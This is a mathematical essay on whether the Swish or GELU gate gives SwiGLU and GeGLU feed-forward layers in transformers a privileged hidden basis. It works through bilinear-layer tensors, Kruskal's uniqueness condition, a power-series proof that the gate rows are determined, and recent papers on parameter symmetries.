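# Whether the Swish or GELU gate gives SwiGLU and GeGLU layers a privileged hidden basis

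## What is a privileged hidden basis, and what freedom does a bilinear layer leave?

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer computes a longer vector of hidden values from the vector at each position, then maps those values back to the original width. In most recent models, each hidden value is the product of two numbers, both computed by linear projections of the same input. One of them, the gate, first goes through a smooth function. The layer is called SwiGLU if that function is Swish and GeGLU if it is the similar function GELU.

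Researchers studying what a trained network computes want to analyze such a layer one hidden value at a time. This makes sense only if the hidden values are more than a convenient choice of coordinates. A surveyor can measure a field along any two perpendicular axes, so the choice of axes carries no information about the field. Hidden coordinates form a *privileged basis* when the architecture or the training singles them out, so that rotated coordinates are not equivalent.

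Removing Swish or GELU from a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer makes the layer *bilinear*, and the hidden units of a bilinear layer are only one of possibly many ways to write the function it computes. This alone doesn't show that Swish or GELU restores a basis the bilinear layer has lost, because "changing the basis" can refer to two quite different operations.

### The layer and its gate

Write x for the input, a column of n numbers. The gate matrix G and the value matrix U each have m rows and n columns, the down matrix D has n rows and m columns, and the output is

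y = D(φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Here φ is the Swish or GELU function, applied to each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LLaMA-2-7B has n = 4096 and m = 11008, so each of these layers has about 135 million weights. Papers and code use other names for G, U and D. For instance, *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls them Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj.

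Row i of G, row i of U and column i of D belong together. They make up hidden unit i, with gate row g_i, value row u_i and down column d_i, and the layer is a sum over units:

y = Σ_i d_i φ(g_i·x) (u_i·x).

The unit's gate pre-activation is z = g_i·x. The gate output φ(z) multiplies the value u_i·x, and the product sets how much of d_i goes into the output.

Swish has a parameter β that controls how sharply it bends:

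Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz) = z / (1 + e^(−βz)).

At β = 1, Swish is the function many libraries call SiLU, which SwiGLU models use. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU, max(0, z). At β = 0, the sigmoid equals ½ everywhere and Swish is the straight line z/2, so the layer is bilinear, with a constant factor of ½ that D can absorb. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, note that Swish with β = 1.702 approximates GELU, and that LLaMA, Mistral and PaLM use SiLU while Gemma uses GELU. They also fine-tune a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by moving β from 1 to 0.

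The SwiGLU, GeGLU and bilinear feed-forward layers of transformers come from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which adapted an earlier sigmoid-gated unit, dropped the biases, and attributed the resulting gains to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma checkpoints, all of which have the bias-free form above. Omitting biases simplifies the algebra because it makes a bilinear layer purely quadratic, so doubling x quadruples y. The omission loses no essential generality, since appending a constant 1 to x folds any biases into the weights.

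### Which changes of coordinates can the weights absorb?

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea of a privileged basis into the study of transformers by pointing out that the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, does not have one. If that vector is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings. Applying any invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with entirely different basis dimensions.

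We can test any hidden layer for a privileged basis by multiplying its hidden vector by an invertible matrix M and checking whether the weights on either side can be adjusted so that the layer still computes the same function. The coordinates are arbitrary if this works for every M, and the basis is privileged if it works only when M reorders the coordinates, rescales them one by one, or does both.

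A linear hidden layer has hidden vector h = Ax and output y = Dh. Replacing A with MA and D with DM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged because DM⁻¹MAx = DAx.

With a ReLU in between, h = ReLU(Ax). The matrix D can still absorb M⁻¹, but A can absorb M only if some new matrix A′ satisfies ReLU(A′x) = M·ReLU(Ax) for all x. Each hidden value is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises on the other, with a crease where the two sides meet. A mixture of two hidden values has two creases, but a single ReLU unit has only one. So unless two rows of A are parallel, M can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). A negative factor fails because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

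Elhage and colleagues described this in 2022 as the activation function breaking the symmetry. They typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis. They cautioned that a privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron represents something, but does not guarantee that it does. In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A second caution is that the test examines only the architecture, not training. In trained transformers, the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary, although the test implies they should be. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its steps separately for each coordinate. A layer whose weights can compensate for any rotation can therefore still have special axes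 after training.

### The bilinear layer as a tensor

Remove φ and the layer reads

y = D(Gx ⊙ Ux) = Σ_i d_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x).

Each output is now a weighted sum of products of two input entries. Collect the weights for output k and inputs a and b in one number, T_kab = Σ_i D_ki G_ia U_ib, and the layer becomes

y_k = Σ_ab T_kab x_a x_b.

The array T is a third-order tensor, meaning it has three indices. It is a sum of one term per hidden unit, and unit i's term contains every product of an entry of d_i, an entry of g_i and an entry of u_i. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed this rewriting because it allows an MLP layer to be analyzed with linear algebra. If the input is a sum of several features, the output is a sum over pairs of features, and each pair can be studied separately. An ordinary feed-forward layer with a ReLU or GELU has no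 such split. At LLaMA-2-7B's sizes T would have 4096³ entries, about 69 billion, which is impractical to store, but T is useful here because it describes the layer without mentioning hidden units.

It describes slightly too much, however. Fix an output k and look at the matrix T_k with entries T_kab. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part A satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

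xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx.

The antisymmetric part of T contributes nothing to the output, as Pearce and colleagues point out, because its contribution equals its own negative and must therefore be zero. The function depends only on the symmetrised tensor S_kab = ½(T_kab + T_kba), so two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors agree.

In a bilinear layer, a unit's gate row g_i and value row u_i enter S in the same way, so swapping them changes nothing. One can also multiply the gate row by a and the value row by b, provided that one divides the down column by ab. A single unit has no other freedom, because a product of two linear functions factors into linear functions in only one way, up to order and scale. A Swish or GELU gate leaves less freedom, since the scale ambiguity that Shi and Fu identify lies only between the value row and the down column. Any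 further freedom in a bilinear layer must come from changing several units together.

### Two units that compute x₁² + x₂²

The smallest trade needs two inputs and two units. Let the first unit have gate row and value row (1, 0), let the second have (0, 1) for both, and give them the same down column d. The layer computes

y = d(x₁² + x₂²).

If we rotate the rows of both units by an angle θ, the first unit squares p = x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ and the second squares q = −x₁sin θ + x₂cos θ. Rotation preserves the squared length of a vector, so p² + q² = x₁² + x₂², and every θ gives a pair of units that computes the same function. Someone inspecting the first unit would report a detector for the first input at θ = 0 and a detector for the sum of the two inputs at θ = 45°. Both reports would be correct about the unit, but neither would tell us anything about the function that the other doesn't. With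 a Swish gate on these two units, the rotated pairs would no longer be equivalent.

The weights of a bilinear layer cannot absorb every rotation of its hidden vector. In the example, the hidden vector is (x₁², x₂²), and rotating it by 45° turns one coordinate into (x₁² + x₂²)/√2. A bilinear unit computes the product of two linear functions, one from its gate row and one from its value row. Such a product is zero along at least one line through the origin, but x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin, so no bilinear unit can compute the rotated coordinate.

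The general reason is that the elementwise product does not commute with rotation. If Gx = (1, 0) and Ux = (0, 1), their elementwise product is (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) under any rotation. But rotating the two vectors by 45° before multiplying them gives (−½, ½). Ranks also show this for generic weights. The symmetric matrix of one unit's product has rank at most two, while a mixture of two units usually has rank four, so no single unit can match it. Apart from special cases, then, the bilinear layer absorbs only permutations and scalings (here of either sign). By the absorption test, it therefore has a privileged basis even without Swish or GELU, because the multiplication itself acts on individual coordinates.

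The circle of unit pairs shows a different freedom, *re-decomposition*, which means writing the same function with a different set of units. The new hidden values need not be the old ones in other coordinates. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the original pair of units gives the hidden vector (1, 1) both times, while the pair at 45° gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two pairs compute different quantities that have the same sum. No matrix or other function can turn the first set of hidden values into the second, because it would have to map (1, 1) to both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

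In a bilinear layer, neither Gx nor Ux has a privileged basis on its own, but their elementwise product does. Sharkey can easily be misread here because his remarks apply only to the separate vectors. He treats Gx as a vector that modifies "default output features" in Ux, and he calls the choice of those features "somewhat arbitrary" because linear transformations "do not imply any particular privileged basis". He suggests using the singular vectors of the value matrix, directions taken from the data, or the output of independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions. Besides the two matrices, his formula for the tensor includes an array with a 1 wherever its three indices coincide and 0 elsewhere. That array represents the elementwise product, and rotating the hidden coordinates fills in its zeros. The layer still multiplies unit by unit even if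 its features are described by singular vectors, which are patterns across the hidden units.

### Coordinates that belong to an output direction

If the function of a bilinear layer does not determine its hidden units, one can look for a description that the function does determine, as Pearce and colleagues do in their two papers. In the earlier paper, they argue that nonlinear activations hamper interpretation in two ways. The activations create complicated interactions between input features, and they make the neurons a privileged basis, which prevents researchers from transforming to a basis of features or working easily with linear combinations of neurons. Pearce and colleagues therefore analyze the layer's tensor instead of its hidden units.

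The method starts from a direction v in the output space, for example the direction that raises the score of one particular answer. The layer's output along v is a quadratic function xᵀQx with the symmetric matrix

Q = Σ_i (v·d_i) · ½(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ).

A real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_j and perpendicular eigenvectors e_j, so

v·y = Σ_j λ_j (e_j·x)².

The sum has at most n terms, each a square, and no term mixes two eigenvectors. Since Q depends only on the function, two layers that compute the same function with different units have the same decomposition. The eigenvectors give a kind of canonical coordinates, but only for the output direction v. Another output direction has its own eigenvectors, which generally overlap with those for v. The method also cannot supply preferred axes when the function has none. In the example of x₁² + x₂², the two eigenvalues are equal, so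 any pair of perpendicular vectors is a valid set of eigenvectors.

The eigenvectors are stable on small problems. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained shallow bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits and took one output direction per digit. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were non-negligible. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and their cosine similarity between training runs was 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. In language models of up to 335 million parameters, the output directions came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many rarely active features. For most of these features, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the feature's strength, where it was active, with a correlation above 0.75. This is good evidence that the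 functions have a stable and simple structure along the chosen directions. The comparison between runs covered only eigenvectors, so it doesn't show whether the hidden units also recur.

One of their examples also shows why a canonical description need not be the natural one. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that becomes active after words such as "not" and promotes positive words like "good". Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Most of the work is an interaction between features for negation and features for negative sentiment, and neither group interacts much with itself. The eigendecomposition reports this as a difference of two squares. But a difference of two squares is a product:

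0.62(e₁·x)² − 0.66(e₂·x)² = ((0.79e₁ + 0.81e₂)·x) ((0.79e₁ − 0.81e₂)·x),

with rounded coefficients. A single bilinear unit could compute it. "Negation times sentiment" is surely how a person would rather put it, and the function is the same either way. Pearce and colleagues are themselves wary here, and expect that the enforced right angles between eigenvectors may limit interpretability when many eigenvalues matter.

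### How large is the freedom?

Re-decomposition is cheap if one may add units. The identity

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼((g + u)·x)² − ¼((g − u)·x)²

turns every bilinear unit into two squaring units, so a layer with m units always has an alternative with 2m. The eigendecomposition, carried out for a full set of output directions, may need far more than that. The harder matter is whether a *different* set of m units can do the work of the original m.

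The freedom to rotate in the two-unit example depended on the units sharing a down column. If they instead have non-parallel columns d₁ and d₂, turning their rows through θ as before adds the term (d₁ − d₂) x₁x₂ sin 2θ to the output, so the rotations no longer give a circle of equivalent pairs. When d₁ and d₂ are nearly equal, this term is small, and a rotation may still change the function only slightly.

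For larger layers the classical tool is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Define the k-rank of a set of vectors as the largest number k such that *every* choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. Let k_D, k_G and k_U be the k-ranks of the down columns, the gate rows and the value rows. Kruskal's condition is

k_D + k_G + k_U ≥ 2m + 2,

and where it holds, the m terms of the tensor T are unique up to order and scale. It works as one would hope in the small example. With a shared down column the k-ranks are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5 and fall short of the required 6; with non-parallel columns they add up to exactly 6.

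The condition fails at the sizes of LLaMA-2-7B. Vectors with 4096 entries have a k-rank of at most 4096, so the left side cannot exceed 12,288, while the right side is 2 · 11008 + 2 = 22,018. Kruskal's theorem could cover at most 6,143 units with inputs and outputs of this width.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so a bilinear layer of this size may still have a unique decomposition even though it fails the condition. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness for almost all tensors of a given shape at ranks well above Kruskal's limit, and a count of equations suggests why. A second set of units would have to reproduce all 69 billion entries of T, or about 34 billion distinct entries after symmetrisation, with only 135 million adjustable weights. Even in the symmetrised case there are about 250 equations for each unknown, so any solution other than the original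 would be a coincidence.

Trained weights may contain such coincidences, though, because training does not draw weights at random. "Almost all" means all but a set of zero volume, and weights that give two units parallel down columns are in that set. Pearce and colleagues found only short lists of important eigenvalues in trained tensors, which suggests that these tensors differ from random ones and makes it risky to rely on theorems about the random case.

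There is a further gap between the theorem and the question. Kruskal's condition concerns T, and the function determines only the symmetrised tensor S. Take the two squaring units once more, with columns d₁ and d₂ that are not parallel. The condition holds, so T has a single decomposition. Yet

x₁²d₁ + x₂²d₂ = x₁²(d₁ + d₂) − (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)d₂,

and the right-hand side is again a bilinear layer with two units. It has a different T and the same S. (It is also one of the special cases that slip through the absorption test, since its hidden values x₁² and x₁² − x₂² are linear combinations of the old ones.) Even a layer that met Kruskal's condition could therefore have a second set of units that computes the same function.

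Saying that a Swish or GELU gate *restores* a privileged basis assumes that a bilinear layer has lost it, but the architecture alone does not determine how large that loss is. When units share a down-projection column, the loss is real, as the circle of equivalent pairs shows. In a bilinear layer with generic weights, the gate may restore almost nothing beyond the scale of the gate row and the distinction between gate and value rows.

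## What exactly does the Swish or GELU gate fix?

Swish and GELU are each the sum of a linear function and an even function (one symmetric about zero). The linear part gives a bilinear layer, which can be re-decomposed to the extent that its weights allow. The even part removes that freedom, except in a few degenerate arrangements of the weights. One line of algebra separates the two parts, and the output of the whole layer splits the same way, so the split can be measured there.

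### The bilinear half and the even half

The sigmoid equals ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). Likewise Φ(z), the normal probability inside GELU, equals ½ + ½ erf(z/√2), where erf is the error function. Multiplying each by z gives

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2),

GELU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) erf(z/√2).

Both tanh and erf are odd functions, so they change sign when their argument does. Multiplying an odd function by z gives an even function, which has the same value at z and −z. The second term is therefore the *even part* of the gate, written e(z) from here on. For example, at z = 2, the line contributes 1 and the even part contributes 0.762, so Swish is 1.762. At z = −2, the line contributes −1 and the even part is still 0.762, so Swish is −0.238.

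Putting φ(z) = z/2 + e(z) into the layer gives

y(x) = ½ D(Gx ⊙ Ux) + D(e(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

A SwiGLU or GeGLU layer is exactly the sum of half the bilinear layer with the same three matrices and a layer whose gate is only the even part of Swish or GELU.

The two pieces respond differently when x changes sign. In the bilinear piece both Gx and Ux change sign, so their product stays the same. In the even-gated piece the gate output stays the same and only the value changes sign. Without biases, then,

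y(x) + y(−x) = D(Gx ⊙ Ux),

y(x) − y(−x) = 2 D(e(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Anyone with a trained layer can check this by feeding it a vector x and then −x, adding the two outputs, and comparing the sum with the output of the bilinear layer built from the same weights. The two should agree to within rounding error. 32-bit precision or higher is best, because adding or subtracting outputs of similar size can magnify rounding errors. Even without access to the weights, one can check that doubling x quadruples the sum, as it must for x of any size. Doubling x makes the difference between the two outputs grow eightfold when x is very small, but only about fourfold when x is large, because e(z) approaches |z|/2.

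Most models with such layers first normalise the input with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and rescales its entries. Negating the input to RMSNorm negates its output, so one can negate the vector before normalisation instead. In a layer with biases, one has to negate the gate and value biases along with x. The "antipodal" pairs in the title of Shi and Fu's paper on extracting the weights of such layers are also opposite inputs of this kind.

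The sum y(x) + y(−x) is itself a bilinear layer, so everything in the previous section applies to it. One can compute Pearce and colleagues' eigenvectors for the sum in any SwiGLU model, and they describe it exactly. One can also write the sum with different units wherever the weights allow, so if the gate fixes the units, it must do so through the difference y(x) − y(−x).

### Why the function determines the gate rows

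Suppose two layers compute the same function, one with weights G, U, D and the other with weights G′, U′, D′ and perhaps a different number of units. Assume that neither layer has a zero unit (one whose gate row, value row or down column is zero) and that no two gate rows in the same layer are equal or opposite. Then the two layers have the same units.

Since the functions agree at x and at −x, their differences agree as well, and the two even-gated pieces are equal:

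Σ_i d_i e(g_i·x)(u_i·x) = Σ_j d′_j e(g′_j·x)(u′_j·x).

The next step is to expand e as a power series. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, write out the series for both gates. The first terms of the even part are

Swish: e(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/48 + z⁶/480 − …

GELU: e(z) = (1/√(2π)) (z² − z⁴/6 + z⁶/40 − …)

and every even power from z² onward has a nonzero coefficient. The Swish series converges only for |z| below π, but this does no harm, since the argument uses small inputs only.

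Now replace x by tx for a small number t, and compare the two sides power by power in t. The term in z^(2k) contributes the power t^(2k+1), with the same coefficient on both sides. That coefficient isn't zero, so it cancels, and what remains is

Σ_i d_i (g_i·x)^(2k) (u_i·x) = Σ_j d′_j (g′_j·x)^(2k) (u′_j·x) for every k = 1, 2, 3, …

One equation between two functions has become an infinite list of equations between polynomials. The particular shape of Swish or GELU has dropped out.

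Bring all terms to one side and sort them by gate row, treating g and −g as the same row because even powers do not distinguish them. Each row g then comes with a matrix W_g. If only the first layer has the row, W_g is d_i u_iᵀ. If only the second has it, W_g is −d′_j u′_jᵀ, and if both have it, W_g is the difference d_i u_iᵀ − d′_j u′_jᵀ. In this notation the whole list reads

Σ_g (g·x)^(2k) W_g x = 0 for every k.

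For almost every x, the numbers (g·x)² are all nonzero and all different, because two of them coincide only if x is perpendicular to the sum or the difference of two gate rows, and neither the sum nor the difference is zero. We fix such an x, divide the equation by the largest (g·x)^(2k), and let k grow. Each of the other terms is then multiplied by a ratio smaller than one, raised to a growing power, so it goes to zero. If two gate pre-activations are 1.1 and 1.0, for example, the hundredth power of the first is about 14,000 times that of the second. Only the term with the largest (g·x)² remains, so its W_g x must be zero. We then remove that term and repeat the argument with the next largest, until none is left.

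So W_g x = 0 for every gate row and almost every x, and every W_g must therefore be the zero matrix. If a gate row occurred in only one of the layers, its W_g would be d_i u_iᵀ or −d′_j u′_jᵀ, and neither is zero. Every gate row of one layer is therefore a gate row of the other, up to sign and with the same length, and the layers have equally many units. For each matching pair of units, d_i u_iᵀ = d′_j u′_jᵀ. This product determines the column and the row up to a scale factor c, so u′_j = c u_i and d′_j = d_i/c.

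The argument depends on the gate's power series having infinitely many terms. Cutting Swish off after its first even term gives the gate z/2 + z²/4. In a layer with two inputs and one output, each unit with this gate computes a polynomial with terms of degree two and three only. Two variables allow three monomials of degree two and four of degree three, so any eight units satisfy a linear relation. Adding any multiple of that relation's coefficients to the down weights leaves the output unchanged. The same happens with any polynomial gate if the layer is wide enough. The series for Swish and GELU have infinitely many higher powers, so width alone never forces such a relation. The higher powers also fix the length of a gate row. Doubling the row multiplies the z² term by 4 and the z⁴ term by 16, and no single factor in the down column can undo both.

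A SwiGLU or GeGLU layer that meets the assumptions has no alternative that also meets them, regardless of the number of units, whereas a bilinear layer with m units always has an alternative with 2m units.

### The sign of a gate row

The even-gated piece leaves the sign of each gate row open, and the bilinear piece nearly always settles it. Since φ(z) = z/2 + e(z),

φ(−z) = −z/2 + e(z) = φ(z) − z.

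Reversing the gate row of unit i therefore changes the layer's output by −d_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x), which is one bilinear term. A product of two nonzero linear functions can't be zero for every x, so reversing one gate row always changes the function.

Reversing several rows at once can leave the function unchanged if their bilinear terms cancel. For example,

y = d (Swish(x₁) x₂ − Swish(x₂) x₁)

has two units whose bilinear terms are x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂. Reversing both gate rows subtracts x₁x₂ and adds it back. The cancellation depends on an exact coincidence among the weights. At LLaMA-2-7B's sizes, the bilinear terms are 11,008 vectors in a space of about 34 billion dimensions, so for generic weights they are linearly independent and no set of them adds up to zero.

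The same identity, rearranged as φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, explains why the assumptions exclude opposite gate rows. Two units with gate rows g and −g, the same value row u, and down columns d and −d together compute d (g·x)(u·x), which is a bilinear unit. Four Swish units can therefore compute x₁² + x₂² exactly, and their gate and value rows can be rotated through any angle, just as in the bilinear layer. The SwiGLU and GeGLU architectures thus allow re-decomposition, but only for pairs of units with exactly opposite gate rows or in other exact coincidences, such as units that share a gate row.

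### What the weights can still absorb

The table lists weight changes that leave a bilinear layer's function unchanged and shows how each affects the function of a layer with a Swish or GELU gate. The results for the gated layer hold for generic weights.

| Change to the weights | Bilinear layer | Swish or GELU gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder whole units | same function | same function |
| Multiply u_i by c, divide d_i by c | same function | same function |
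| Multiply g_i by c, divide d_i by c | same function | different function, unless c = 1 |
| Reverse the signs of g_i and d_i | same function | different function |
| Swap g_i and u_i | same function | different function |
| Replace several units by a different set | same function, where the weights allow it | different function |

Here c is any nonzero number, so u_i and d_i can change sign together. The value u_i·x doesn't pass through a nonlinearity, so its scale is free.

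The Swish or GELU gate fixes the scale of the gate row because both functions bend over a definite range of z. The down column can absorb a nonzero factor c from the gate row only if φ(cz) = cφ(z) for all z. Swish's linear part, z/2, satisfies this for any c, but the leading terms of its even part are c²z²/4 on the left and cz²/4 on the right, which forces c = 1. ReLU's even part is |z|/2, which has no preferred scale, so in a ReLU-gated layer the down column can absorb any positive factor from the gate row.

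Swapping a unit's gate and value rows leaves its output unchanged in a bilinear layer, but generally changes it when the gate uses Swish. Write a = g_i·x for the gate pre-activation and b = u_i·x for the value. Since Swish(a) = a·sigmoid(a), the original unit outputs ab·sigmoid(a), while the swapped unit outputs ab·sigmoid(b). These agree for all inputs only if the two rows are identical. With a = 2 and b = 1, the original gives 1.762 and the swapped unit gives 1.462. The gate row can therefore be distinguished from the value row.

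In the absorption test of the previous section, the weights can absorb a matrix M applied to the hidden vector only if each row of M turns the old hidden values into something that a single gated unit could compute. For a Swish or GELU gate under the present assumptions, the independence just shown means that such a row can have only one nonzero entry, so M can only reorder and rescale the hidden values, without exception. The same holds for a bilinear layer with generic weights, but some weights give exceptions, such as the pair x₁² and x₁² − x₂².

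The residual stream can also still be rotated, but this freedom is a property of the whole model, not of the layer. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses it to align models before merging them. The rotation changes the entries of g_i, u_i and d_i but not the products g_i·x and u_i·x, so the hidden units stay the same and only their input and output coordinates change.

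### Two Swish units on a circle

Take the two units that computed x₁² + x₂² in the bilinear layer and put Swish on their gates. With the shared down column left out, the output is

y = x₁·Swish(x₁) + x₂·Swish(x₂).

Without Swish, the output depends only on the distance r from the origin, so the pair could rotate freely. Swish's effect can be measured by recording y/r² at several angles from the first axis on a circle of radius r. The straight line z/2 alone would give 0.500 at every angle.

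| Angle | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 45° | 0.518 | 0.670 | 0.944 |
| −45° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 180° | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.018 |

The first and last rows show the parity test. Points at 0° and 180° are opposite inputs, and their entries add up to 1 in every column, as the bilinear layer requires. Half the difference between them is the even-gated piece, which is 0.025, 0.231 and 0.482 for the three radii.

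Rotating the rows of both units by 45°, as the bilinear layer permitted, makes the pair compute at 0° what the original pair computes at −45°. At 0° and r = 1, the rotated pair gives 0.500 and the original gives 0.731, so the two pairs compute different functions. At r = 4, the original output is nearly twice that of the rotated pair.

At r = 0.1 the gap is only 0.025, but it has the same structure. For small r,

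y/r² ≈ ½ + (r/4)(cos³θ + sin³θ),

where θ is the angle. The second bracket peaks at 0° and 90°, exactly along the two gate rows, whatever the radius. Shrinking the circle makes the ripple shallower without moving its peaks. Someone who could measure the output precisely enough would find the same two axes at r = 0.001 as at r = 1.

### What recent papers list and what they prove

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 state the symmetries of SwiGLU, usually to merge models or design training algorithms. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) looks for the permutation that best matches the hidden units of two language models before transferring skills between them, and applies it to the gate, value and down matrices together. Li and Shen add a scaling symmetry, in which each unit's value row is multiplied by any nonzero factor and its down column is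 divided by the same factor, with the gate unchanged. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, cover GeGLU as well as SwiGLU and note that the hidden dimension has permutation symmetry but not full rotation symmetry. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, points out that rescaling the gate matrix is not a symmetry.

All of these statements agree with the table above. But they only list some changes that work and some that fail, so they cannot rule out that a change nobody has thought of also works.

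The remaining scaling leaves the layer's function unchanged but affects its weight gradients and training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of a model's components by the size of their weight gradients, as long as the gradients involved are not zero, and applies this to the value–down scaling of SwiGLU units. Such a ranking of hidden units reflects the choice of c as much as anything the layer computes. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), a model with 123.8 million parameters resumed training after its value–down pairs and similar pairs in attention were rescaled. The rescaling barely changed the validation loss at first, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than without it.

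The result that comes closest to a completeness proof for SwiGLU is about a different object. A *conservation law* is a quantity computed from the weights that stays constant during training, in the idealised case of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whatever the training data. Tran and colleagues prove that for a SwiGLU layer the quantities

‖d_i‖² − ‖u_i‖², one for each hidden unit,

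account for all conservation laws, up to a technicality about disconnected regions of weight space. None of them involves the gate matrix. An ordinary feed-forward layer with Swish or GELU and no separate value projection has no conservation laws at all, apart from constants. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, where steps have a finite size, the conserved quantities drifted slowly, and faster at higher learning rates, as the theory predicts.

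Each of these conservation laws corresponds to the freedom to scale u_i against d_i, but they don't prove that this is the only freedom. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that independent conservation laws always come with independent symmetries, but that some symmetries have no corresponding conservation law. Its example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden values and two outputs, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conservation laws. The remaining symmetry is the rotation of the two hidden coordinates. Counting conservation laws can therefore miss a rotation of the hidden units, which is the symmetry we need to rule out to show that the basis is privileged.

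The calculation inside the proof by Tran and colleagues does rule out a hidden rotation, however, even though symmetries do not appear in their theorem. The calculation uses only the fact that, at each setting of the weights, a conservation law's gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which some training example could push the weights. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a continuous symmetry moves the weights in a direction with the same property. For almost all weights, applying the calculation to that direction leaves only the scalings of u_i against d_i, one per unit. SwiGLU therefore has as many conservation laws as independent continuous symmetries, and no hidden rotation. The calculation cannot detect a jump, such as a permutation, or a distant second set of weights that computes the same function. The power-series argument covers those cases too.

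For some other kinds of layers, researchers have directly proved complete lists of symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the classical result for tanh networks: under known conditions, two networks compute the same function only if they differ by reordered units and reversed signs. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), whereas reversing the sign of the gate's input in SwiGLU introduces a bilinear term. According to the same survey, ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For multi-head attention, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) cites a theorem that the known symmetries are the only ones for almost all weights.

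*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) states that ordinary GELU layers, which have no value projection, have only the permutation symmetry. For ungated networks more generally, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats the degenerate cases with a method much like the matrices W_g above. It sorts neurons into classes by their incoming weights and assigns each class one total, which stays fixed when neurons duplicate one another, cancel out, or have aligned or opposite incoming weights.

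In September 2026, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) still described the symmetries of most architectures other than tanh and ReLU networks as an open question. None of the papers discussed here proves a complete list of symmetries for SwiGLU or GeGLU that includes jumps between distant weights. The power series gives a short proof for a single layer without biases, but nothing above settles the much harder case of a stack of such layers joined by attention and normalisation.

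Zhao and colleagues also point out that the functions must agree on all inputs, or at least on all inputs in some small region, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite list. They construct explicit families of weight changes that preserve the outputs of an ungated layer on any batch with fewer inputs than the layer has hidden units, because some units can compensate for changes in others. The same is true of a gated layer. On 10,000 inputs, the 11,008 hidden values of a LLaMA-2-7B layer always satisfy at least 1,008 independent linear relations, and adding the coefficients of any of these relations to the rows of D leaves all 10,000 outputs unchanged. A test set of this size can therefore reveal that two layers differ, but it can't show that a layer's units are the only possible ones.

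### Exact, but possibly tiny

The power-series argument uses the function only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of zero. In exact arithmetic, the gate rows are therefore just as definite in a layer whose gate pre-activations never exceed 0.001 in magnitude as in one whose pre-activations reach 10. But at z = 0.001 the even part of Swish is only 1/2000 of the linear part, z/2, and bfloat16, the number format many language models run in, can round a value by up to one part in 256. In the layer with small pre-activations, one could swap gate and value rows, or rotate units that share a down column, and the output would change by less than the rounding error.

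## Does the value projection stay free of a basis?

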